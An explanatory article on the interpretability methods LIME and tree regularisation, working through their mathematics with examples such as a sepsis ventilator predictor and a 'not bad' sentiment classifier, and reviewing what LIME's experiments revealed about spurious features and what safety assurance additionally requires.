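# LIME and tree regularisation: what they show about a neural network's decisions, and why safety assurance needs more

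## What it means to ask which inputs drive a decision

LIME and tree regularisation are methods for helping people understand why a neural network gives its outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a model's behaviour around a single prediction with a much simpler model. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced tree regularisation, which trains a network so that a short series of yes-or-no tests can approximate its predictions. People tend to want such methods most where a wrong output could hurt somebody.

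Intensive care is one such setting, and the 2017 tree regularisation paper provides an example. Its data come from 11,786 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For every hour of a patient's stay, a network receives 35 vital signs and laboratory results, including the patient's breathing rate, the oxygen level in the blood and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes in (FiO2). The network estimates the probability of each of five outcomes, one of which is that staff put the patient on a mechanical ventilator. Suppose it puts that probability at 85% for one patient at one hour. A doctor who has to act on that figure might reasonably ask where it came from.

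### What the network computes

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces any negative sum with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer. A last function converts the final score *s* into a probability between 0 and 1, usually with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 2 becomes about 88%.

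Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's outputs with the recorded outcomes, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the weights encode whatever regularities helped with prediction. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

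All the weights are there for anyone to inspect, so it may seem odd that the doctor cannot just read them. A toy network with two inputs shows the difficulty. Let *r* be the breathing rate and *o* the blood oxygen level, each measured as a distance from the average patient. One unit computes *r* − *o* and the other computes *r* + *o*, both replacing negative results with zero, and the final score is the first unit minus the second. Now raise *r* from 1 to 2:

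| Blood oxygen *o* | Score at *r* = 1 | Score at *r* = 2 | Effect of faster breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (low) | 3 | 4 | raises the score |
| 0 (average) | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 (high) | −3 | −4 | lowers the score |

The weights on *r* are the same in every row, but the effect of *r* on the output depends on which units are active, and that depends on the other input. With two units, a patient reader can work this out on paper.

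The ventilator network is far larger. It processes a sequence of hours, so it keeps a running summary of the patient and updates it each hour. In one version the summary is 100 numbers, and by the paper's equations the updating step alone has 40,500 weights. This is still small by current standards. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, which no human could follow from input to output. According to OpenAI, each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. A reader therefore cannot expect to find one neuron that stands for "struggling to breathe".

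### Models a person can read

Some models are simple enough to read directly. A linear model gives each input one weight and adds up the products. An invented one for the ventilator task might be

score = −1 + 0.8 × FiO2 + 0.5 × breathing rate − 0.6 × blood oxygen,

again with each input measured as a distance from the average. As Molnar, in *Interpretation*, explains, raising a numerical input by one unit changes the output of such a model by exactly that input's weight. Take a patient with values 2, 1 and −1. FiO2 contributes 1.6 to the score, breathing rate 0.5 and blood oxygen 0.6, and with the starting value of −1 the total is 1.7, or a probability of about 85%. Those three contributions are an example of an input attribution, meaning a score for each input feature that states how much it contributed to the model's output. For a linear model the attribution falls straight out of the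 formula.

A decision tree works by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input with a cutoff. Here is an invented tree for the same task:

- If FiO2 is 60% or lower, predict no ventilator.
- If FiO2 is above 60% and the patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute, predict a ventilator.
- If FiO2 is above 60%, breathing is slower than that and blood oxygen is below 60 mmHg, predict a ventilator. Otherwise predict none.

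Anyone with the patient's chart can run this model by hand in a few seconds. This property is called simulability, meaning that a person can work through every step from input to prediction in reasonable time. The definition comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which spells it "simulatability".

Trees and linear models are not always simulable, though. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also points out that simulability might refer to the size of the whole model or to the work involved in one prediction, and for trees these can differ greatly. A balanced tree with 1,024 end points is too large to take in at a glance, yet a prediction for any one patient involves only ten tests. Researchers who want readable trees usually have to limit their size. *Interpretable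 ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

### Dependence, rule and rightness

A doctor who asks why the network output 85% could be asking which inputs that figure depends on. For example, it might have changed a lot with a different breathing rate but not with a different sodium level. An input attribution is an answer to this question.

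The doctor could instead be asking what rule the network uses to combine those inputs. Many different rules could use FiO2, breathing rate and blood oxygen. One might predict a ventilator when blood oxygen is low, and another when it is high. A fast breathing rate might matter for every patient, or only for patients already receiving extra oxygen. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, distinguish explaining a prediction, which may simply involve describing features, from simulating it, which takes both the features and a procedure for turning them into an output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, similarly points out that someone can know which part of an image matters to a network without knowing what the network does with that part.

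Finally, the doctor may want to know whether the rule is right for the task. Studying the network alone cannot settle this, because the answer also depends on medical knowledge, where the data came from and how the hospital intends to use the prediction. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain the difference using terms from philosophy. Explanation methods are descriptive because they show how a model produces a prediction. A normative explanation gives good reasons for a belief or an action, and McDermid and colleagues hold that these reasons must come from the people who built the model and decided to use it.

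A model can be wrong for its job even when people can see its inputs and its rule clearly. In a well-known case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues, a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

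The ventilator data contain a milder version of the same gap. The recorded outcome is whether staff applied ventilation, so the network learns to predict what staff did, which is probably close to what patients needed but not the same. Neither an attribution nor a rule would show how much the two differ.

A related problem is the spurious feature, an input that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. An ID number does not cause illness, so a model that relied on it could score well on held-out records from the same source and then fail on new patients. Identifying the inputs that drive a decision can show that the model depends on the ID number, but it takes someone who knows what an ID number is to recognise that it shouldn't.

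### One prediction or the whole model, during training or after it

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the 85% for this patient at this hour, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all the patients it might be used for. Ribeiro and colleagues link this distinction to trust. A doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction needs to trust that prediction, and a hospital deciding whether to install the system needs to trust the model. In their example of a local explanation, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and the doctor can compare that short list with what they know.

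An input that matters a lot for one patient may hardly matter across the whole ward, and vice versa. Regional explanations, which Wu and colleagues developed in 2019, fall between these two scales. Each covers a group that experts already treat as distinct, such as patients in a surgical unit, for whom an intensive care doctor may follow different rules of thumb.

The other distinction is about timing. A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody produces after training, without changing the model. The finished network is fixed, and the method has to make what it can of it. The alternative is to build readability in from the start. The most direct way is to use a small tree or a short linear model in place of the network, which is what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. A less drastic way is to keep the network and change what training rewards. Training normally minimises prediction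 error, and developers often add a penalty for some unwanted property:

total cost = prediction error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Common penalties discourage large weights. The reason to hope that a penalty for being hard to follow might work is that networks with quite different weights often predict about equally well, so there may be a more readable one among them at little cost in accuracy.

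LIME is a local, post-hoc method. It explains one prediction of any finished model by fitting a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the original model's outputs on inputs near the one being explained. Tree regularisation, at least in its 2017 form, is global and acts during training by penalising networks that only a large decision tree could imitate.

Tree regularisation, however, falls partly on each side of this distinction. It still produces a network with thousands of weights that nobody can step through. A person instead reads a distilled tree, which is a decision tree trained on the network's predictions to imitate it. Craven and Shavlik distilled a tree from an ordinary network in 1996, but tree regularisation is new in that it prepares the network for distillation during training.

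### How to describe the quality of an explanation

Both methods explain a complicated model with a simpler one, so the explanation's fidelity matters. Fidelity is how closely the simpler model's predictions agree with those of the original over a stated set of inputs. For distilled trees, Wu and colleagues measured it in 2017 as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same prediction. For LIME, the relevant inputs are those near the one whose prediction is being explained, and the simpler model may match the original closely there and nowhere else.

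Fidelity, a tree's agreement with the network, is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is agreement with what happened to the patients. A tree that reproduces all of a bad network's predictions, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity and is the right tree for finding out what is wrong with the network.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when somebody recomputes it or changes the input slightly. If two patients differ by one breath a minute and the network gives them nearly the same probability, a stable method would give nearly the same explanation for both. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, from the same textbook as the overview chapter, names two sources of instability. The method may react strongly to small changes in the input, or it may include a random step, such as drawing a sample, that comes out differently each time.

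*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes that researchers have not agreed on how to use these words, so what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Verification and validation are two of the terms engineers use when deciding whether an aircraft, reactor or medical device is fit to use. Both require objective evidence: verification shows that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation shows that it meets the needs of its intended use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system.

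Suppose a hospital has a written requirement that the ventilator network raise an alert for at least 95 of every 100 patients whom staff later ventilate. Running the network on past records and counting the alerts is verification. The network might pass and still be useless, for example because the requirement did not mention time and the alerts come too late for anyone to prepare. Finding that out is part of validation. Validation need not involve live patients, since the conditions of use can be real or simulated, according to Electropedia's *validation* entry (2024), part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. Machine learning developers also use "validation" for the much narrower exercise of checking a model against data held back from training.

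Both activities serve the broader aim of safety assurance, which is to establish justified confidence that a system is safe in its intended setting. A doctor may feel confident in the ventilator network after a month without incident, but assurance requires reasons that an outsider could examine and dispute.

Those reasons usually go in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice back six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive industries. For the ventilator network, the case would contain claims about what could go wrong and how the hospital prevents or limits it, each supported by test results and other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, defines a safety case in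 terms of safety for a given application in a given operating environment. A case that holds for one intensive care unit would therefore need a fresh argument, and probably fresh evidence, before it covered an emergency department.

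## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME sends a model altered copies of an input and uses the predictions it gets back, without needing access to the model's weights. The same procedure therefore works on a neural network, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) or anything else that turns inputs into numbers. The method has become very widely used. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, reports that 21,343 papers had cited the original paper by January 2025.

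### Pieces to switch on and off

LIME begins with an interpretable representation of the input, which is a set of human-readable pieces that it can switch on and off. For a text, the pieces are usually its distinct words. For an image, they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME uses this representation because the inputs a model receives are often useless for an explanation. Many text classifiers, for example, first convert each word into a long list of numbers called a word embedding, and people would learn little from being told which of those numbers mattered.

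Let *x* be the original input in the form the model takes, and let *x′* be a row of ones, one for each piece. An altered copy, or perturbation, is a row *z′* of the same length with a zero for each missing piece, and *z* is that copy translated back into a form the model can process. *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016 that introduced the method, uses the sentence "I hate this movie". For this sentence, *x′* is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the row (1, 1, 0, 1) translates back to "I hate movie". If the model works with embeddings, the shortened sentence is still embedded, but the explanation is about words.

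### Drawing the copies and weighting them

Two words have only four on-off versions, so LIME could try them all. One example image in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) has 72 pieces, or superpixels, which give about 5 × 10²¹ versions, so LIME uses a random sample of *N* copies. In the 2016 paper's version, it first draws at random how many pieces to keep and then draws which ones. The model makes a prediction *f*(*z*) for each copy, which for a classifier is the probability of the class in question. LIME fits a separate linear model for each class to be explained.

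A copy that has lost most of its words may tell us little about the original. LIME deals with this by giving each copy a weight based on its closeness to the original:

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / σ²)

Here *D* is the distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. An unaltered copy has *D* = 0 and a weight of 1. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at 2σ it is 0.02. With a small σ, only the nearest copies have much weight, and with a very large one, all copies count about equally. Ribeiro and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, but suggest cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between two rows of numbers, and straight-line distance for images.

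### Fitting the surrogate

The local surrogate *g* is a linear model with one weight *w*ⱼ for each piece *j*:

*g*(*z′*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z′*₁ + *w*₂*z′*₂ + …

LIME looks for the *g* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))² + Ω(*g*)

The sum adds up the squared gap between the model's prediction and the surrogate's for every sampled copy, multiplied by the copy's closeness weight, so errors near the original count the most. The last term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity. In principle *g* could be another simple model, such as a decision tree with its depth as the penalty, but Ribeiro and colleagues work only with linear models. They set a hard limit of *K* pieces with a nonzero weight, so Ω is zero within that limit and infinite above it.

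Finding the exact minimum would mean comparing every possible set of *K* pieces. A text with 100 distinct words has 1.2 billion sets of six. The 2016 algorithm takes a shortcut in two stages:

1. It selects *K* pieces with Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a charge proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. When the charge is high enough, every weight is zero. As LIME lowers the charge, pieces enter the model, generally with the more useful ones first, and LIME stops once it has *K* of them.
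2. It fits the weights of those *K* pieces again by weighted least squares, without the charge. Lasso is good at selecting pieces, but it also shrinks their weights towards zero.

The LIME package has since moved away from this procedure. According to its documentation, to choose six pieces or fewer it adds them one at a time by default, and to choose more than six it fits all the pieces and keeps those with the largest weights. It then does the final fit by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large weights. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that at the default settings the result is practically indistinguishable from ordinary least squares. The software also fits the constant term *w*₀, which the 2016 paper's formula leaves out.

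LIME shows the user a list of weights, each of which estimates how much the presence of one piece of the input raises the probability. In an example from the 2016 blog post, a random forest assigns a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP", which come from the message's header, have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Anyone with access to the model can check these weights by deleting both words, which should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The post reports that the forest's actual prediction is close to that.

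LIME spends nearly all its running time querying the model, so that time depends on *N* and the model's speed, not on the size of the dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classification network, took around ten minutes. These figures are from 2016 and were measured without graphics processors or parallel computing, but Knab and colleagues still list running time among LIME's known problems.

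### Text, images and tables

The general recipe does not settle what it means to switch a piece off, and the answer varies with the type of data. These are the software's usual defaults:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A piece | a distinct word | a superpixel | an input staying within its original range |
| Switching it off | delete every occurrence | fill the patch with its average colour | draw a value from another range |
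| How many change | any number, all equally likely | about half | about three quarters |
| Copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | straight-line |

LIME treats each distinct word in a text as one piece and deletes all its occurrences together. If a classifier depends on word order, the user can set the software to treat each position separately and replace deleted words with a placeholder. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) show in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that, with cosine distance, a copy's weight depends only on the proportion of distinct words it has lost. By their formula, a copy missing a tenth of its distinct words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50 and one missing nine tenths has 0.02.

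For each altered copy of an image, the software replaces each superpixel with probability one half. With 72 superpixels, nearly every copy has between 23 and 49 of them replaced, so LIME hardly ever queries the model on a picture close to the original. The software fills each replaced superpixel with its average colour, whereas the 2016 paper used grey. A patch of even blue sky looks much the same after this filling, and Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a patch could get a weight near zero even if the model relies on it. To display the result, the software usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive weights. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a plain-language introduction by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), uses a photo of a tree frog as its example and presents the explanation as the same photo with everything but the top patches greyed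 out.

LIME handles tables differently from text, because a patient's breathing rate cannot be absent in the way a word can. By default, it divides the values of each input into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data. If the ventilator patient's breathing rate falls in the top quarter, the piece is "breathing rate in the top quarter". To make a copy, the software picks one of the four ranges at random for each input and then draws a value within it. The piece counts as present if the chosen range is the same as the patient's. The explanation therefore assigns a weight to a range, which is often more informative than a single weight for breathing rate.

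For tables, the squared distance *D*² is the number of inputs that have moved to another range. The default kernel width σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, and the software's kernel divides by 2σ², whereas the 2016 paper divides by σ². These settings make the "local" neighbourhood broad, since even a copy in which all 35 of the patient's inputs have moved gets a weight of 0.41.

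The ventilator network also reads a sequence of hours, and the package has a version for such networks that treats each input at each hour as a separate column. With 35 inputs, a 24-hour record would have 35 × 24 = 840 columns, and the explanation might show ten of them.

LIME also works on more recent language models. Interpreto, a software library for explaining these models, includes a version of LIME that can treat each word as a piece and use the number of words that differ as the distance.

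### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose a film review contains the phrase "not bad", and a classifier gives the review a 0.80 probability of being positive. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat "not" and "bad" as the only two pieces and keep the rest of the review fixed. The classifier, which is invented for this example, gives 0.40 if only "not" remains, 0.10 if only "bad" remains and 0.50 if neither does. There are only four versions, so we can use each one once instead of sampling at random. Let *D*² be the number of words removed and let σ be 1.

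Removing one word then multiplies a copy's weight by e⁻¹, or 0.368, and removing both multiplies it by 0.368 twice. Because the weights have this product form, the least-squares solution is easy to find by hand. The surrogate's weight for "not" is an average of what adding "not" does in each of the two possible contexts:

- If "bad" is there, adding "not" takes the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, a change of +0.70.
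- If "bad" is missing, adding "not" takes it from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10.

The first context counts 1 and the second counts 0.368, which gives

*w*(not) = (0.70 − 0.10 × 0.368) / 1.368 = 0.485.

For "bad" the two changes are +0.40 (from 0.40 to 0.80) and −0.40 (from 0.50 to 0.10), so

*w*(bad) = (0.40 − 0.40 × 0.368) / 1.368 = 0.185.

The constant term is 0.072. For the full review the surrogate predicts 0.072 + 0.485 + 0.185 = 0.742, against a true value of 0.80. Its other predictions are further off:

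| Words left | Classifier | Weight of copy | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| "not" only | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| "bad" only | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.07 | +0.43 |

More copies would not help, since the fit already uses every version there is. The trouble is that the effect of each word depends on the other. The classifier's four answers fit this formula exactly:

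*f* = 0.50 − 0.10 × not − 0.40 × bad + 0.80 × (not × bad),

where "not" and "bad" are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. The last term is an interaction, meaning an effect that appears only when both words are there. A linear surrogate has no such term. It has one number for each word and has to spread the 0.80 over the numbers it does have. As a result, LIME reports that "not" and "bad" both count towards a positive review, although each word on its own lowers the probability.

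How the surrogate spreads the interaction depends on the kernel width:

| Kernel | "not" | "bad" | Constant | Surrogate, both words | Surrogate, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide (all copies equal) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| σ = 1 | 0.485 | 0.185 | 0.072 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Very narrow (limit) | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

If LIME weights all samples equally, "bad" gets a coefficient of zero because it raises the classifier's predicted probability in one context as much as it lowers it in the other. With a very narrow kernel, each word's coefficient approaches the effect of deleting that word from the actual review, and the surrogate matches the classifier on the original and on the two versions with one word deleted. But it then predicts an impossible probability of −0.30 when both words are deleted.

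I don't think any one of these rows is the correct explanation.

The narrow kernel describes what happens if someone deletes a single word, while the wide one describes a word's average effect across all the versions of the text. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, so a reader who sees "bad: +0.185" needs to know which width was used.

The limit *K* can hide the problem altogether. With *K* = 1, LIME would keep "not", still with a weight of 0.485, and leave "bad" out of the explanation.

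### Limits the authors stated

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure in their 2016 paper, writing that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They propose measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result. The software returns such a measure, R², which is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

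R² is useful, but it also depends on the kernel. If we weight the copies as in the fit, R² for the "not bad" example is 0.36 with equal weights and 0.68 with σ = 1, and it approaches 1 as the kernel narrows. The surrogate with the near-perfect score is the one that predicts −0.30 for a review with neither word. A high R² therefore shows that the surrogate fits well on the copies that carried weight, and perhaps on very little else.

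Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin returned to the phrase two years later in *Anchors* (2018), which shows LIME explanations for two sentences, one with "not bad" and one with "not good". Someone who had seen only the first explanation might expect "not" to count towards a positive prediction for the second sentence, but it doesn't. *Anchors* calls this problem unclear coverage, because the explanation doesn't indicate which other inputs it applies to. This may be a bigger problem for the reader than the errors in the table above, because even an accurate local surrogate can mislead someone who applies it to the next review.

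The choice of pieces also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". The toning covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels cannot capture it, though LIME would still produce a set of weights. A representation that included colour toning as a piece could reveal the pattern, but somebody would have to suspect the toning first.

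The authors also left open how many copies are enough.

### SP-LIME: choosing which explanations to read

Judging a whole model takes more than one explanation, but nobody can read thousands of them. The 2016 paper therefore adds a procedure called submodular pick (SP-LIME), which selects a small set of explanations that together cover as many of the model's important features as possible. The size of the set, *B*, is the number of explanations the person is willing to read.

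SP-LIME starts by running LIME on every input in a collection and arranging the results in an explanation matrix *W*. Each row is an input, such as a review, and each column is a piece, such as a word. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the absolute size of word *j*'s weight in the explanation of review *i*, or zero if the word is not in that explanation. Each word then gets an overall importance:

*I*ⱼ = √(*W*₁ⱼ + *W*₂ⱼ + … + *W*ₙⱼ)

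A word that helps explain many reviews scores higher than one that appears in a single explanation, though the square root keeps very common words from dominating. The coverage of a set of reviews is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each word counts once, so a second review explained by the same words adds nothing.

Here is a small invented example with three reviews and time to read two. To keep it simple, every nonzero entry is 1.

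| | dull | slow | plot | cast | witty | moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Review C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Importance | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Finding the best set is easy here, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 reviews from 1,000. SP-LIME instead uses a greedy rule, adding the review that increases coverage the most at each step. In the example, it takes review C first, which gives a coverage of 5.66. Either of the other reviews then adds one new word, bringing the total to 6.66. Reviews A and B together would have covered all six words and scored 7.66, so the greedy choice reaches 87% of the best possible coverage.

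The greedy rule guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This is because coverage is submodular, meaning that a review adds no more to a set than it would add to a smaller set inside it. At any step, adding all *B* reviews of the best set would close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible coverage. At least one of them must therefore close 1/*B* of the gap or more on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *B* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*B*)ᴮ of the best coverage, which is always less than 1/e. For two picks, the guarantee is 75%.

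The guarantee concerns the words in the explanations, and any errors in the explanations carry over. The matrix also doesn't record whether a word counts for or against a verdict. Once SP-LIME has picked a review in which "not" counts towards a positive verdict, a review in which "not" counts against one adds nothing more to the score for that word. SP-LIME could easily pass over the "not good" review that would have corrected a reader's impression. Even so, people in the LIME paper's experiments were better at choosing between two classifiers when they saw these picks than when they saw random ones.

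Explaining every input first can be slow. By default, the software explains a random sample of 1,000 inputs and picks five. That takes 50 minutes at three seconds per explanation, and would take about a week at the ten minutes that Inception needed.

The pick step has a more basic problem with images, because the columns of the matrix would have no meaning. A column can stand for the word "dull" in every review, but the twelfth superpixel of one photo has nothing to do with the twelfth superpixel of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that comparing patches by features such as their colours might work, but they left the pick step for images to future research.

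## What LIME has revealed about trained models

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME mostly on text classifiers they trained themselves, and none of the models in those experiments was a complete neural network. In their 2016 paper, they also applied LIME to a complete network, Inception, but only as an illustration. Inception gave a photo of an acoustic guitar a 0.32 probability of showing an electric guitar and 0.24 of showing an acoustic one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have, so the mistake looked reasonable.

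### Recovering the words a model uses

The most basic test of LIME is whether it finds the inputs a model uses. For most models nobody knows which inputs those are, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two kinds of model that people can read, decision trees and linear models with few nonzero weights. They trained both kinds to tell positive reviews from negative ones, once on 1,600 book reviews and once on 1,600 DVD reviews, and limited each model to ten words for any one review. LIME then explained predictions on 400 further reviews, with ten words in each explanation. On average, the explanations contained more than 90% of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

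This figure is recall, the share of the words the model used that LIME finds, so irrelevant words in LIME's list don't lower it. If a tree used only four words to judge a review, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100%.

A simpler method that removed words one at a time did much worse on trees than on linear models. Removing a single word often makes no difference to a tree's prediction. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect effects that appear only when words are removed together.

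In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of random forests with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other and test accuracies at least 5% apart. A simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such words. Over 800 runs, this user picked the forest with the higher test accuracy more often with LIME than with the one-word-at-a-time method. However, the simulated user always recognised an artificial word, which a real person might not.

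### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The experiments with real people used messages from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, told the two apart with 94.0% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

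Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each topic to see how the classifier would do elsewhere. They also trained a second version after removing many of the words they expected to be useless outside the newsgroups.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little that applied to them. Anyone choosing a classifier by accuracy on the held-out messages would still have picked it.

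In each version of the experiment, 100 crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations covered six messages and showed six words for each. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier in every version, and best when they saw LIME explanations of messages that SP-LIME had selected. Since the one-word-at-a-time method also worked well, much of the benefit probably came from seeing influential words at all.

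The experiment had no group that saw the messages without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same data and still missed its serious problems.

In a further experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked words to delete, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the results, giving 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With SP-LIME choosing the messages, workers removed about 200 words along each path, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those words. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know these pages existed. I find this the most convincing of the 2016 results, because it measures the explanations'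 effect on accuracy on new data and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them.

The repair worked because a fairly small number of words caused most of the problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) describes a case where that isn't so. The data are 21,417 genuine articles from a single news agency and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles, a clue that a word list should expose. But removing the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles only lowered the classifier's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, from 0.99 to 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left it at 0.93. The classifier was picking up the agency's general style, and it did barely better than chance at ranking claims from another dataset. Verma read the weights directly from linear models and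 did not need LIME, but anyone deleting words from LIME's short lists would have had the same problem.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

For the best-known LIME experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a linear classifier on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

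The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw the classifier's predictions for ten photos, without explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mislabelled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies, then answered the same questions after seeing the photos with LIME's explanations. Three independent readers judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

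| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group. Some of it may have come from looking at the photos a second time, and the study had no comparison group that did so without explanations. Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow, and the explanations seem to have helped them choose it over their other guesses.

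### What the 2016 experiments leave open

In all these experiments, the researchers knew about the fault before anyone looked for it. They had added the artificial words and chosen the snowy photos, and they knew about the newsgroup headers. LIME could also display the fault, as either a word or a patch of snow. The participants could then recognise it as a fault, since people don't need training to doubt that "Posting" is evidence of atheism.

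Faults in real systems can be much harder to see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies networks that rely on traces of JPEG compression, which viewers mostly cannot see. Like sepia toning, these traces can run through a whole image, so LIME's patches are poorly suited to showing them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. If a diagnostic network used that information, a radiologist might look at the patches LIME highlighted and see nothing wrong.

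### Later tests on image networks

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in neural networks and checked whether 15 attribution methods, including LIME, would reveal them. In one test they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images was 97% accurate on backgrounds alone. They then compared each method's output with a map that put all the weight on the background, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME did pick up the background, scoring 0.59 against this map and 0.88 against a less strict one that allowed some parts of the background to matter more than others.

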